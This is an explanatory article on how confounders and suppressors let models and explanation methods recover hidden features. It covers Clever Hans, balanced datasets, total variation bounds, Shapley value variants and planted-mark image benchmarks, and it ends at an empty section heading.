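# How Confounders Let Models and Explanation Methods Recover Hidden Features

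## What it means to recover a hidden feature through a confounder

Recovering a hidden feature through a confounder means inferring a property that the input leaves unstated from another property that tends to go with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 72 invented people, one of whom is called Mohammad Aziz. Suppose a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next) is given the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked for his favourite food. Its training text contained nothing about this man, but it could still infer from his name that he is Pakistani, and from that that he likes biryani, which is the food listed in his entry. The entry also lists Kashmiri chai as his drink and cricket as his sport, so someone who knew only his name could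 guess a good part of it.

The answer itself is fine, but problems arise when someone treats it as evidence for a further claim, such as that the model had learned facts about Mohammad Aziz or that a tool for reading the model's internals had found such facts there.

### The terms

The favourite food is the *hidden feature*, the property that the input doesn't state and that a model or explanation method has to recover. In a classification task, the hidden feature is the label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a program that sorts pet photographs. A *confounder* is any other feature that varies with the hidden one in the data and can stand in for it, as Aziz's apparent national origin does for his favourite food.

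A *suppressor* is a feature that has no statistical association with the label but helps a model predict it by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model predicts the disease better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces this to collider bias, in which two independent variables become associated once a variable that both influence is held fixed. If blood pressure rises with both age and the disease, then of two patients with the same high reading, the younger is more likely to be ill, because age accounts for less of the younger patient's reading.

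Suppressors make it harder to interpret an *attribution method*, which scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that, in practice, such methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors. If age scored high, a reader could not tell from the score whether age carries information about the disease or only helps the model correct the blood pressure reading.

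*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. For example, when a language model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", each of its layers produces a long list of activations for every word or piece of a word. The *target model* is the model whose internals someone wants to explain, such as the copy of Meta's Llama that Li and colleagues trained on biographies of invented people.

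A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, for instance the country "Pakistan" from the activations that Aziz's name produces. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) repeats standard cautions about probes, including that they establish correlation rather than causation and that dataset quirks affect their results. A probe might well find "Pakistan" in the activations of a model that doesn't use it.

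A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. The verbalizers in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answer questions, and in one test they had to name a secret word that the target model would hint at but never state.

### Common causes and mere stand-ins

"Confounder" has a stricter meaning in epidemiology. In *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, Ikram (2019) describes it in simple terms as a common cause of the exposure (the treatment or habit under study) and the outcome. Under an older definition, a confounder only had to precede the exposure and be associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that this definition fails because controlling for some variables that meet it introduces bias where there was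 none. They compare six candidate definitions and settle on one under which a confounder belongs to some minimal set of pre-exposure variables, meaning that controlling for the whole set removes the bias but leaving out any member brings it back. They call a variable that reduces the bias without removing it a "surrogate confounder".

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "confounder" less strictly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, observes that they tend to apply the word to any feature that a model exploits as a shortcut, and recommends keeping it for the causal meaning. The two usages can refer to different things. In the survey's running example, a classifier has to sort landbirds from waterbirds, and the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. In the looser usage, the confounder is the water. But if a bird's build and abilities determine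 both where it lives and which group it belongs to, then they are the common cause, and so the confounder in the causal sense, even though they are the evidence the classifier ought to use.

In Aziz's case the two senses happen to meet, since a person's national origin plausibly influences both the name and the diet. The name itself is a confounder only in the loose sense. Nobody likes biryani because of being called Mohammad, and the name is at most a proxy for the common cause. (Epidemiologists have a use for proxies too: Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, advise controlling for them when the common cause itself went unmeasured.)

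The looser sense is the useful one for recovery, because a model can guess a hidden feature from an association alone, whatever the causal direction. The direction matters when someone intervenes. For example, renaming Aziz would change the model's guess about his taste in food but not his actual taste.

### In the data and in the evaluation

A confounder can act in two places. In the data, it lets a model predict the label without the intended evidence. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), where an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The pictures came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the image-recognition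 challenge that used them overlooked the tags for years.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the images held back for testing often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images. A model that relies on the tag therefore keeps its high score through selection and testing, but fails later on horses without tags.

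*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations of this sort, which come from how the data were sampled, from those that already exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. In either case, a model tends to use the shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended evidence. What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be the proper evidence and the plumage would be the confounder.

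Evaluations of explanation methods, such as verbalizers and heat maps, test whether the method reports what is going on inside the target model. A confounder lets the method give the expected answer without reading the model. Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it but prompting the model does not. Many test questions can be answered without privileged information. If the target model has just read about the United States and the question concerns the currency, any competent language model will say "dollar". On the question sets that earlier work had used, Li and colleagues found that a model given only the input text matched or beat verbalizers with access to the activations.

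Topic can be a confounder, just as the name can. A description of a passage about tax law will help a reader answer many questions about the passage, even if the description contains no specific details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore compares each explanation with that of a closely related text for which the right answer is different. If a judge did just as well with the related text's explanation, the topic would account for the judge's success.

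In a related comparison, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help a predictor anticipate a target model's behaviour. Predictors given any of the three tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript, although similar tools had clearly helped with narrowly fine-tuned models.

A confounder in the data and a confounder in the evaluation can occur separately, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. In the horse classifier example, a heat map that highlights the copyright tag is correct about the model, and it shows that the model uses the tag to identify horses. A heat map that highlights the horse would satisfy most viewers but be false. An examiner who scored heat maps by how well they covered the horse would therefore reward the false heat map.

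### Why a correct answer leaves the route open

Suppose the target model has learned from the biographies it was trained on that Mohammad Aziz likes biryani. A verbalizer receives the model's activations and answers "biryani". It may have read the stored fact from the activations. It may instead have read only the name, which the activations also carry, and guessed the dish from associations learned in its own training. If the question mentions the name, the verbalizer may not have used the activations at all. All three routes produce the same answer, so the answer isn't evidence for one over another. Repeating the test on a hundred people doesn't help if their favorite foods all fit their names.

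Even when a confounder makes an answer easy to guess, the verbalizer may have reached that answer by faithfully reading the target model. Telling the two apart requires a case where guessing and reading lead to different answers. For example, one version of the dataset gives Aziz a taste for asado, an Argentine barbecue. A verbalizer that answers "asado" has very probably read something in the target model, while one that still answers "biryani" has very probably guessed.

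### Clever Hans

The first well-known investigation to work this way was of a horse named Hans, owned by the Berlin mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. In the early 1900s, Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people concluded in September 1904 that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and published the results in 1907.

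Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports that when the horse Hans was shown cards with numbers on them, he tapped correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8 per cent of 49 trials when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, he was correct 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not. Pfungst worked out that questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped him. Pfungst then asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and deliberately stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

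*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the lesson to verbalizers whose makers judge them by how well the original activations can be reconstructed from the words. Like Hans's correct taps, a successful reconstruction confirms the output but leaves open how the system arrived at it.

### Three versions of a dataset

Pfungst's trials already included the three conditions that most later experiments rely on. The confounder is either present and predicts the answer, present but balanced so that it no longer predicts the answer, or absent.

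| Condition | Clever Hans | Cats and dogs with a watermark | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Questioner in view, knows the number | Watermark goes with one class | Names fit country, food and sport |
| Balanced | Questioner in view, does not know the number | Watermark tells nothing about the class | Same names, shuffled attributes |
| Absent | Blinders hide the questioner | No watermark in the training images | Made-up names, countries and foods |

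The image column describes *Feature salience* (2026), where the watermark is a *planted feature*, one the experimenters add so that they know its relation to the label. The last column describes the three versions of the dataset by Li and colleagues.

The cue is visible in both the "present" and "balanced" conditions, and only its link to the answer changes, so any difference in results is due to what the cue predicts. The "absent" condition removes the cue, so comparing it with "balanced" shows the effect of the cue merely being visible. An experimenter who compared only "present" with "absent" could not separate the two effects.

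Balancing also fails to rule out lucky guesses, because some answers are more common than others. Hans often answered 3, which made up a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst, so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct 3. Shuffled attributes have the same weakness, because a guesser who always names a popular sport will sometimes be right. Li and colleagues built the made-up version, with names like Thexyx Lexum, to rule out such guesses as well.

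It is hard to remove a cue completely. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right in a series where the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know them. Made-up material has a different drawback. If a verbalizer fails on it, the verbalizer may have depended on the confounder all along, or the target model may never have learned the facts. Li and colleagues checked for the second possibility by having the target model complete sentences about the made-up people. It recalled most of the facts, while an untrained copy recalled almost none, so the information was present in the target model. This check did not establish whether a verbalizer that had never encountered a word like "spicebowl" could have put that information into words.

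## What theory says a correlated feature can reveal

Suppose tea drinkers and coffee drinkers are equally common in some country, and 70 per cent of the tea drinkers live in the north while 70 per cent of the coffee drinkers live in the south. The preferred drink is the hidden feature and the region is the confounder. Someone who knows only a person's region does best by guessing "tea" for every northerner and "coffee" for every southerner, and will be right 70 per cent of the time.

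A second cue of the same quality doesn't raise accuracy above 70 per cent. If its errors are independent of the first cue's, both cues are right for 49 per cent of people and both are wrong for 9 per cent. They contradict each other for the other 42 per cent, where the guesser might as well toss a coin, so the total stays at 70 per cent. A third cue breaks these ties. All three cues are right for 34.3 per cent of people and exactly two are right for another 44.1 per cent, so a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 83.7 per cent with five cues and 90.1 per cent with nine.

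Majority voting is the best rule here because each cue shifts the odds by the same factor. A cue that is right 70 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favour of the answer it points to, so opposing cues cancel and the side with more cues wins. When cues differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones need more weight. A single cue that is right 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1) outweighs two 70 per cent cues that point the other way (about 5.4 to 1), but not three (12.7 to 1).

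All of this assumes that the cues are independent given the hidden feature, so that among tea drinkers, for example, one cue carries no information about the others. This assumption often fails. Mohammad Aziz's name, favourite drink and sport all reflect his apparent national origin. Suppose that origin matches taste in food for 70 per cent of people, and that each cue indicates the right origin 90 per cent of the time. Then one cue predicts the food with 66 per cent accuracy and three cues with 68.9 per cent. Adding more cues can't raise the accuracy above 70 per cent, because they provide information about the food only through the origin.

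### The most that a cue can give away

There is a general limit that holds however many cues there are and however a rule combines them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, states it for yes-or-no questions in terms of *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of two rates: how often a rule answers "yes" when the truth is yes, and how often it answers "no" when the truth is no. Let S stand for everything the rule sees. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of S in the two classes, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of values:

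balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

To prove this, let A be the set of values of S for which the rule answers "yes". The first rate is the probability of A in the yes class, and the second is one minus the probability of A in the no class. Their average is (1 + d)/2, where d is the probability of A in the yes class minus its probability in the no class. The total variation distance is by definition the largest possible value of d, so it sets the upper limit on the average. A rule reaches this limit if it answers "yes" exactly where S is more probable in the yes class. For the region cue, the distance is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which again gives 70 per cent accuracy. For three independent cues, the distance is 0.568, which gives 78.4 per cent.

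Chen presents this as a known result and uses it to work out what a rule could score on tests of automated explanations without reading the explanation. The result also shows why balancing a dataset works. If S has the same distribution in both classes, the difference is zero for every A, and every rule that sees only S, even a randomized one, has a balanced accuracy of exactly one half.

The whole distribution has to match, though, not just the average. Suppose a cue is always 0 when the label is "no" and equally often −1 or 1 when the label is "yes". Its average is 0 in both classes and its correlation with the label is zero, yet a rule that answers "yes" whenever the cue isn't 0 is always right. Matching cues one at a time can also fail. If the label is "yes" exactly when two coin flips differ (exclusive or, XOR), each flip on its own has the same distribution in both classes, but the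 two together determine the label.

Shuffling, the usual way to balance, matches the distributions only on average. If a dataset of 72 items has a binary cue and a binary label, each split evenly, the share of items on which they agree after a random shuffle typically differs from 50% by six percentage points. An experimenter who needs exact balance has to build it into the dataset.

Ordinary accuracy also rewards always guessing the most common answer, while balanced accuracy does not. If 90 per cent of the true answers are "yes", a rule that always answers "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is one half. This effect is easy to overlook when there are many possible answers, because people expect chance accuracy to be low. Suppose a test about favourite foods has 13 possible dishes, and 40 per cent of people prefer biryani while 5 per cent prefer each of the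 other twelve. After a perfect shuffle, names carry no information about food. Someone who always answers "biryani" still scores 40 per cent, while picking a dish at random would score less than 8 per cent. The guesser's balanced accuracy, which is the hit rate averaged over the dishes, is only one in thirteen, because the hit rate is 100 per cent for biryani and zero for every other dish.

### When two features always coincide

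A confounder that agrees with the hidden feature on 70 per cent of items differs from it on the other 30 per cent. As the agreement rises, there are fewer items from which to learn the difference, and at 100 per cent there are none. Suppose a collection contains only pictures of horses and cars, and every horse picture but no car picture carries a copyright tag. At least four simple rules then classify the collection perfectly.

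| The rule answers "horse" if it finds | Tagged horse | Untagged car | Untagged horse | Tagged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a horse | yes | no | yes | no |
| a tag | yes | no | no | yes |
| both | yes | no | no | no |
| either | yes | no | yes | yes |

The collection contains only the kinds of picture in the first two columns, and all four rules give the same answers on them, so adding more pictures of those kinds would not tell the rules apart. An untagged horse separates the horse rule from the tag rule, but a model that answers "yes" to it could be following either the horse rule or the rule that accepts either feature. Telling all four rules apart requires both new kinds of picture.

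Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence is enough to determine it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to research on the insides of language models. They argue that researchers should say which equivalence class their evidence has narrowed the possibilities to, meaning the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. One of their examples is a method that finds concepts in a model by comparing pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method recovers neither separately.

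Whether two things count as the same depends on what tests the investigator can run. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing, which look and weigh the same, but which a magnet can tell apart. By that reasoning, examining a model's internals might distinguish rules that its answers do not. But reading its activations on the same pictures is not enough. In this collection, the labels for tags are identical to the labels for horses, so a probe trained on one set would be the same as a probe trained on the other. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point that activations may predict whether a model will refuse a request because some earlier concept influences both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and observing the result gives stronger evidence than prediction, although it shows only the effect of that change on the inputs tested.

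*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that receive a list of attributes, and calls attributes that appear only in fixed combinations "support-confounded". It proves that such attributes can be separated given one reference combination and, for each attribute, examples that differ from the reference in that attribute alone. For four yes-or-no attributes of a face (male, smiling, blond, wearing glasses), this means 5 of the 16 combinations. For horses and tags, a picture with neither a horse nor a tag, an untagged horse and a tagged car are enough to separate the four rules in the table.

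Such data show only how glasses change the reference face, here an unsmiling woman without blond hair. It is an assumption that they change a smiling blond man's face in the same way. Demirel and colleagues prove that, without some assumption, the data cannot determine what an unseen combination looks like.

### Inputs that help without being informative

So far, every useful cue has had some association with the label, alone or at least jointly with a cue of the same kind. Suppressors are a stranger case, because a model can depend on one heavily for a reason that has nothing to do with what it reveals. Wilming and colleagues take a minimal example from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. The label z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model receives two inputs:

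x1 = z + s
x2 = s

Here s is noise independent of z, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A model given only x1 does best by predicting the class from its sign, which is right 69 per cent of the time. A model given only x2 is right half the time, which is no better than chance. A model given both can compute x1 − x2 = z and is always right. The best linear model therefore gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1, although x2 is independent of the label. For example, if z is 1 and s is −3, then x1 is −2, which has the wrong sign, but subtracting x2, which is −3, gives the correct value of 1.

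*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) observes that reading these weights as importance suggests that the two inputs contribute equally. If the second instrument recorded the noise at a third of its size, the weight on x2 would be −3, making x2 look more important than x1. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude suppressors.

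They instead propose, as a minimum condition, that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Under this condition, x2 is not important, whatever its weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* turns the condition into a requirement on attribution methods, the *statistical association property*, under which a non-zero score must indicate such an association. Without this property, a large weight on sex in a hiring model is ambiguous in the same way as the age and blood pressure example. It could mean that the model uses sex to predict performance or that it removes sex-related variation from another input, and the two cases call for opposite responses.

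Only some methods meet the condition in this example. A method that scores inputs by the model's gradient (how much the output moves when one input moves a little) returns the weights, so x2 scores −1. A method that scores inputs by their covariance with the model's output gives x2 a score of zero, because the output is z and z is unrelated to s. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. With the numbers above, shuffling x1 raises the average squared error from 0 to 10, and shuffling x2 raises it to 8. Wilming and colleagues derive similar formulas for a dozen or so methods, and earlier tests on synthetic images had shown that many of them highlight suppressors.

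The permutation scores also suggest the objection that the model does use x2. Without it, accuracy falls from 100 to 69 per cent. *Feature salience* states that optimal models must use suppressors to clean up their informative inputs. A developer who deleted x2 because it failed the association condition would make a perfect model less accurate.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "use", which can refer to two different experiments. In the first, someone edits the number in x2 and leaves x1 alone. Raising x2 by 5 lowers the output by 5, so the model depends on x2. In the second, the actual noise rises by 5, x1 and x2 both rise with it, and the output doesn't change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* draws on a case of the second kind to question whether it makes sense to speak of a model "using" a feature at all. That seems too strong, since the first experiment has a clear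 result. The paper's more modest point is more convincing: a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and a regulator who worries about sex discrimination are asking different questions, and no single score can be used to answer both.

The association condition has a problem of its own, which XOR exposes. When the label depends on whether two coin flips differ, neither flip is associated with the label, so neither can be important, and yet together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* makes this objection to scoring features one at a time. (Its own example, the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1, doesn't quite work, because learning that one of them is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from a quarter to a half. With values of −1 and 1 it does.)

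XOR also shows that data alone may not distinguish a cause from a suppressor. Suppose the label records whether two coin flips differ. Both coins are then causes of the label. Now suppose the label comes first, and a faulty instrument reverses its reading of the label whenever a coin lands heads. The model sees both the reading and the coin. Here the coin is pure noise, which makes it a suppressor. Both processes produce exactly the same table of data, with every combination equally frequent, so no calculation on the table can identify the coin's role without knowledge of how the data arose.

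Measuring how well sets of features predict the label doesn't resolve this either. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) construct two datasets in which each of two features explains half of the variation in the outcome and the pair explains all of it. In the first, the features are independent and their effects add up. In the second, they are correlated and so partly redundant, but they also interact, and the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the redundancy. To distinguish such cases, they split each feature's score into what it contributes alone, what it contributes through interaction, and what it shares with other features. For house prices, longitude and latitude predict little separately but a great deal together, whereas nearness to the ocean predicts well alone but adds little once the coordinates are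 available.

### Who gets the credit for a copy

Many attribution methods are based on *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for one item and the average output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one by one.

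The difficulty is estimating the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. The *marginal* version fills in the missing features with values drawn at random from the dataset, regardless of the known ones. The *conditional* version draws them from their distribution given the known values. The two versions agree if the features are independent but can differ if they are correlated. In the simplest case, the model's output is just x1, and a second feature, x2, is an exact copy of x1. Suppose both features average 0 and equal 2 for the item in question.

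| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

In the marginal column, x1 adds 2 whether it joins first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so x1 gets a credit of 2 and x2 gets 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature joins first adds 2, because the copy carries the same information as the original, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1, so the copy gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) attributes equal splits of this kind to symmetry, one of the four axioms that define Shapley values. This axiom gives equal credit to features that are equally informative about the prediction.

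The conditional version gives a partial confounder some of the credit. Let x1 and x2 take the values −1 and 1 and agree 70 per cent of the time, like region and drink. When both are 1, x2 gets 0.2 and x1 gets the remaining 0.8. The marginal version still gives x2 no credit.

Researchers have argued about which version is right since at least 2019. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) object to the conditional version because it credits features that the model ignores. The second paper also found that the conditional version is very sensitive to sparse data. Critics of the marginal version point out that it feeds the model impossible inputs, such as x1 = 2 with its exact copy at −1 in the example above. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows how, when features are correlated but not identical, many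 of the evaluated points lie where the model had little or no training data and has to extrapolate.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions, which they call "interventional" and "observational", depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from four features, which included waist circumference but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it varies with the features the model uses. This credit is misleading about the model's formula, but it could be useful to someone who suspects that a model still depends on a sensitive feature through stand-ins after its developers removed the feature itself.

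They then compared the two versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they took each applicant's top-ranked features and set them to the average, one after another. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is not very surprising, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The second task was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes drove a simulated drug response, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes. This type of model tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a method that spreads credit across the group could recover genes that the model had dropped.

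There is still no consensus on whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends both, noting that the marginal version can show whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index and is much simpler to compute. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional version, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tries a compromise that accounts for how probable each input is and guarantees a feature zero credit only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it.

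*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives a third answer to the question of the copy. It scores a feature by the information it adds beyond the features most closely related to it, so the original and the copy both get zero because each is redundant given the other. The paper treats such disagreements as a sign that the methods measure different quantities, which is the most sensible reading of the dispute. The marginal version measures what would happen to the output if someone changed this input alone, while the conditional version measures what output a person should expect after learning this feature's value.

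Both versions still give credit to suppressors. In the earlier example, with z = 1 and s = −3, the marginal version gives x1 a credit of −2 and the suppressor 3. The conditional version gives x1 about 0.27 and the suppressor about 0.73, so the suppressor gets the larger share even though it is independent of the label. *cc-Shapley* describes a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because of the same collider bias as with age and blood pressure. The paper's version treats the glucose level as if it were set from outside, so breakfast gets no credit. But this version needs a causal diagram and assumes that no common cause is missing from it, which is a strong assumption when someone is looking for unknown confounders.

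The choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values matters most when two features always coincide. Suppose every horse picture in a collection has a tag and no other picture does, and one model uses only the horse while another uses only the tag. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between horse and tag for both models, so they cannot show which model takes the shortcut. Marginal values give all the credit to the horse in the first model and to the tag in the second, because computing them involves running the models on untagged horses and tagged cars, which critics call impossible inputs. How a model behaves on those inputs is a fact about the model, but its training did not determine that behavior, and a second model trained on the same pictures might behave differently.

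## Experiments that plant a confounder in images

When a heat map highlights a copyright tag in an ordinary photograph, it is hard to tell whether the heat map is right, because nobody knows in advance which cues the model has learned. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They train a model on images in which a mark is correlated with one class, confirm that the model uses the mark, and then test whether an explanation method identifies it.

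It is hard to confirm that a model uses the mark, because the model may ignore it if the rest of the picture is enough to determine the answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, where the background showed whether a picture contained a dog or a bird. As with the tagged horses, either cue was enough, so the benchmark counted a heat map that highlighted the animal as wrong even though it might have been correct.

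Their own design makes the mark indispensable:

1. Reassign the labels at random. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r (at least one half) and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that looks only at the original content can then expect to be right at most r of the time, and at r = 0.5 it can only guess.
2. Plant a mark according to the new label, for instance a watermark on every positive image and none on the negative ones.
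3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images with the same kind of mark. If the test set is large, any accuracy well above r must come from the mark.
4. Compute the share of the total importance that a heat map gives to the marked region. With r = 0.5 and near-perfect accuracy, this share should be close to 100 per cent.

The region in step 4 has to be the same for both classes, because a model can also predict "negative" based on the empty corner where the watermark would be.

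Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to tell apart pairs of similar birds, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They planted a blur, a shift in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark in the images. With labels reassigned by coip flip, 70 per cent of the models exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so these models relied almost entirely on the planted change. None of the five attribution methods consistently assigned nearly all the importance to that change. The best method, SHAP, put an average of 69 per cent of the importance in a changed region that covered 40 per cent of the image, where random scores would have put 40 per cent.

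They also varied how visible each change was, for example by enlarging the watermark's lettering. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, even though the models depended just as much on the small ones. This is a problem for anyone searching for unknown shortcuts, because people are most likely to miss the less visible ones without help.

For values of r between 0.5 and 1, both the bird and the mark carry information, and Shapley's formula limits how the credit can be divided between them. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is always right. The mark alone allows 100 per cent accuracy, the bird alone allows at most 80 per cent, and guessing without either gives 50 per cent. Adding the mark first raises accuracy by 50 percentage points, and adding it second raises accuracy by at least 20, so on average it contributes at least 35 of the 50 points to be shared. The mark should therefore get at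 least 70 per cent of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's score for watermarks did fall as r rose, but its scores for the other changes showed no such trend.

A similar test on beer reviews gave a worse result. The only clue to the label was whether a review's articles were all "the" or all "a". Some researchers read a model's attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the total weight, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to try a method in a "dry run" like this, on a model that is certain to use a known feature, before trusting it on a real model.

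### Signals that the user does not know about

Unlike the examiner in these tests, someone checking a real model usually doesn't know where the mark is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class.

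To confirm that a model used the signal, they edited test images instead of reassigning labels. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not placed in the target class, then counted how many moved to that class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85 per cent moved and "normal" if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10 per cent did. They then compared heat maps on a similarity scale on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The scores below are for four attribution methods on hand X-rays with the tag.

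| Measure | Maps compared | Desired similarity | Three other methods | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

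The detection measure applies when the user already suspects the tag and has tagged images to inspect. The cause-for-concern measure applies when the user has no such images. If the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's, the user gets no warning. The false-alarm measure shows whether a map highlights the tag even when the model ignores it.

Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals on the way, scores best on detection but also has the highest similarity on the other two measures, where lower is better. Its maps change little from one model to the other, so its success at detection is weak evidence about the model.

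Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. The cause-for-concern scores of the other three methods are mixed evidence for this. On the paper's scale, they indicate weak similarity, so the maps of the two models did differ. However, an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and the maps of two normal models might differ as much. The evidence against the methods is stronger for the blurred background, which they struggled to detect even when the experimenters knew about it.

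In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable result for some methods. Their models diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images and to none of the negative ones. The test images had the same marks in the same proportions, so the models' scores rose with the proportion of marked images and did not indicate a problem.

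They kept only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added or removed the mark. They measured *confounder sensitivity*, the share of the mark's pixels that are among the 10 per cent most important in the image. They also measured the correlation between the explanation maps with and without the mark, which should be low if the mark changed the diagnosis. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on it, did best. SHAP was excellent on the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, and a small tag fits a patch better than a long thin line does. Guided Backpropagation again scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the mark.

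Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero from a model that never saw the mark in training, which is questionable. Their filter keeps only images where adding the mark changed the model's diagnosis, so the mark did affect the model in those images, and a map that highlights it is arguably correct. Their design also has no balanced version, so it cannot show how the methods treat a mark that the model saw in training but that doesn't predict the diagnosis.

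### What people noticed

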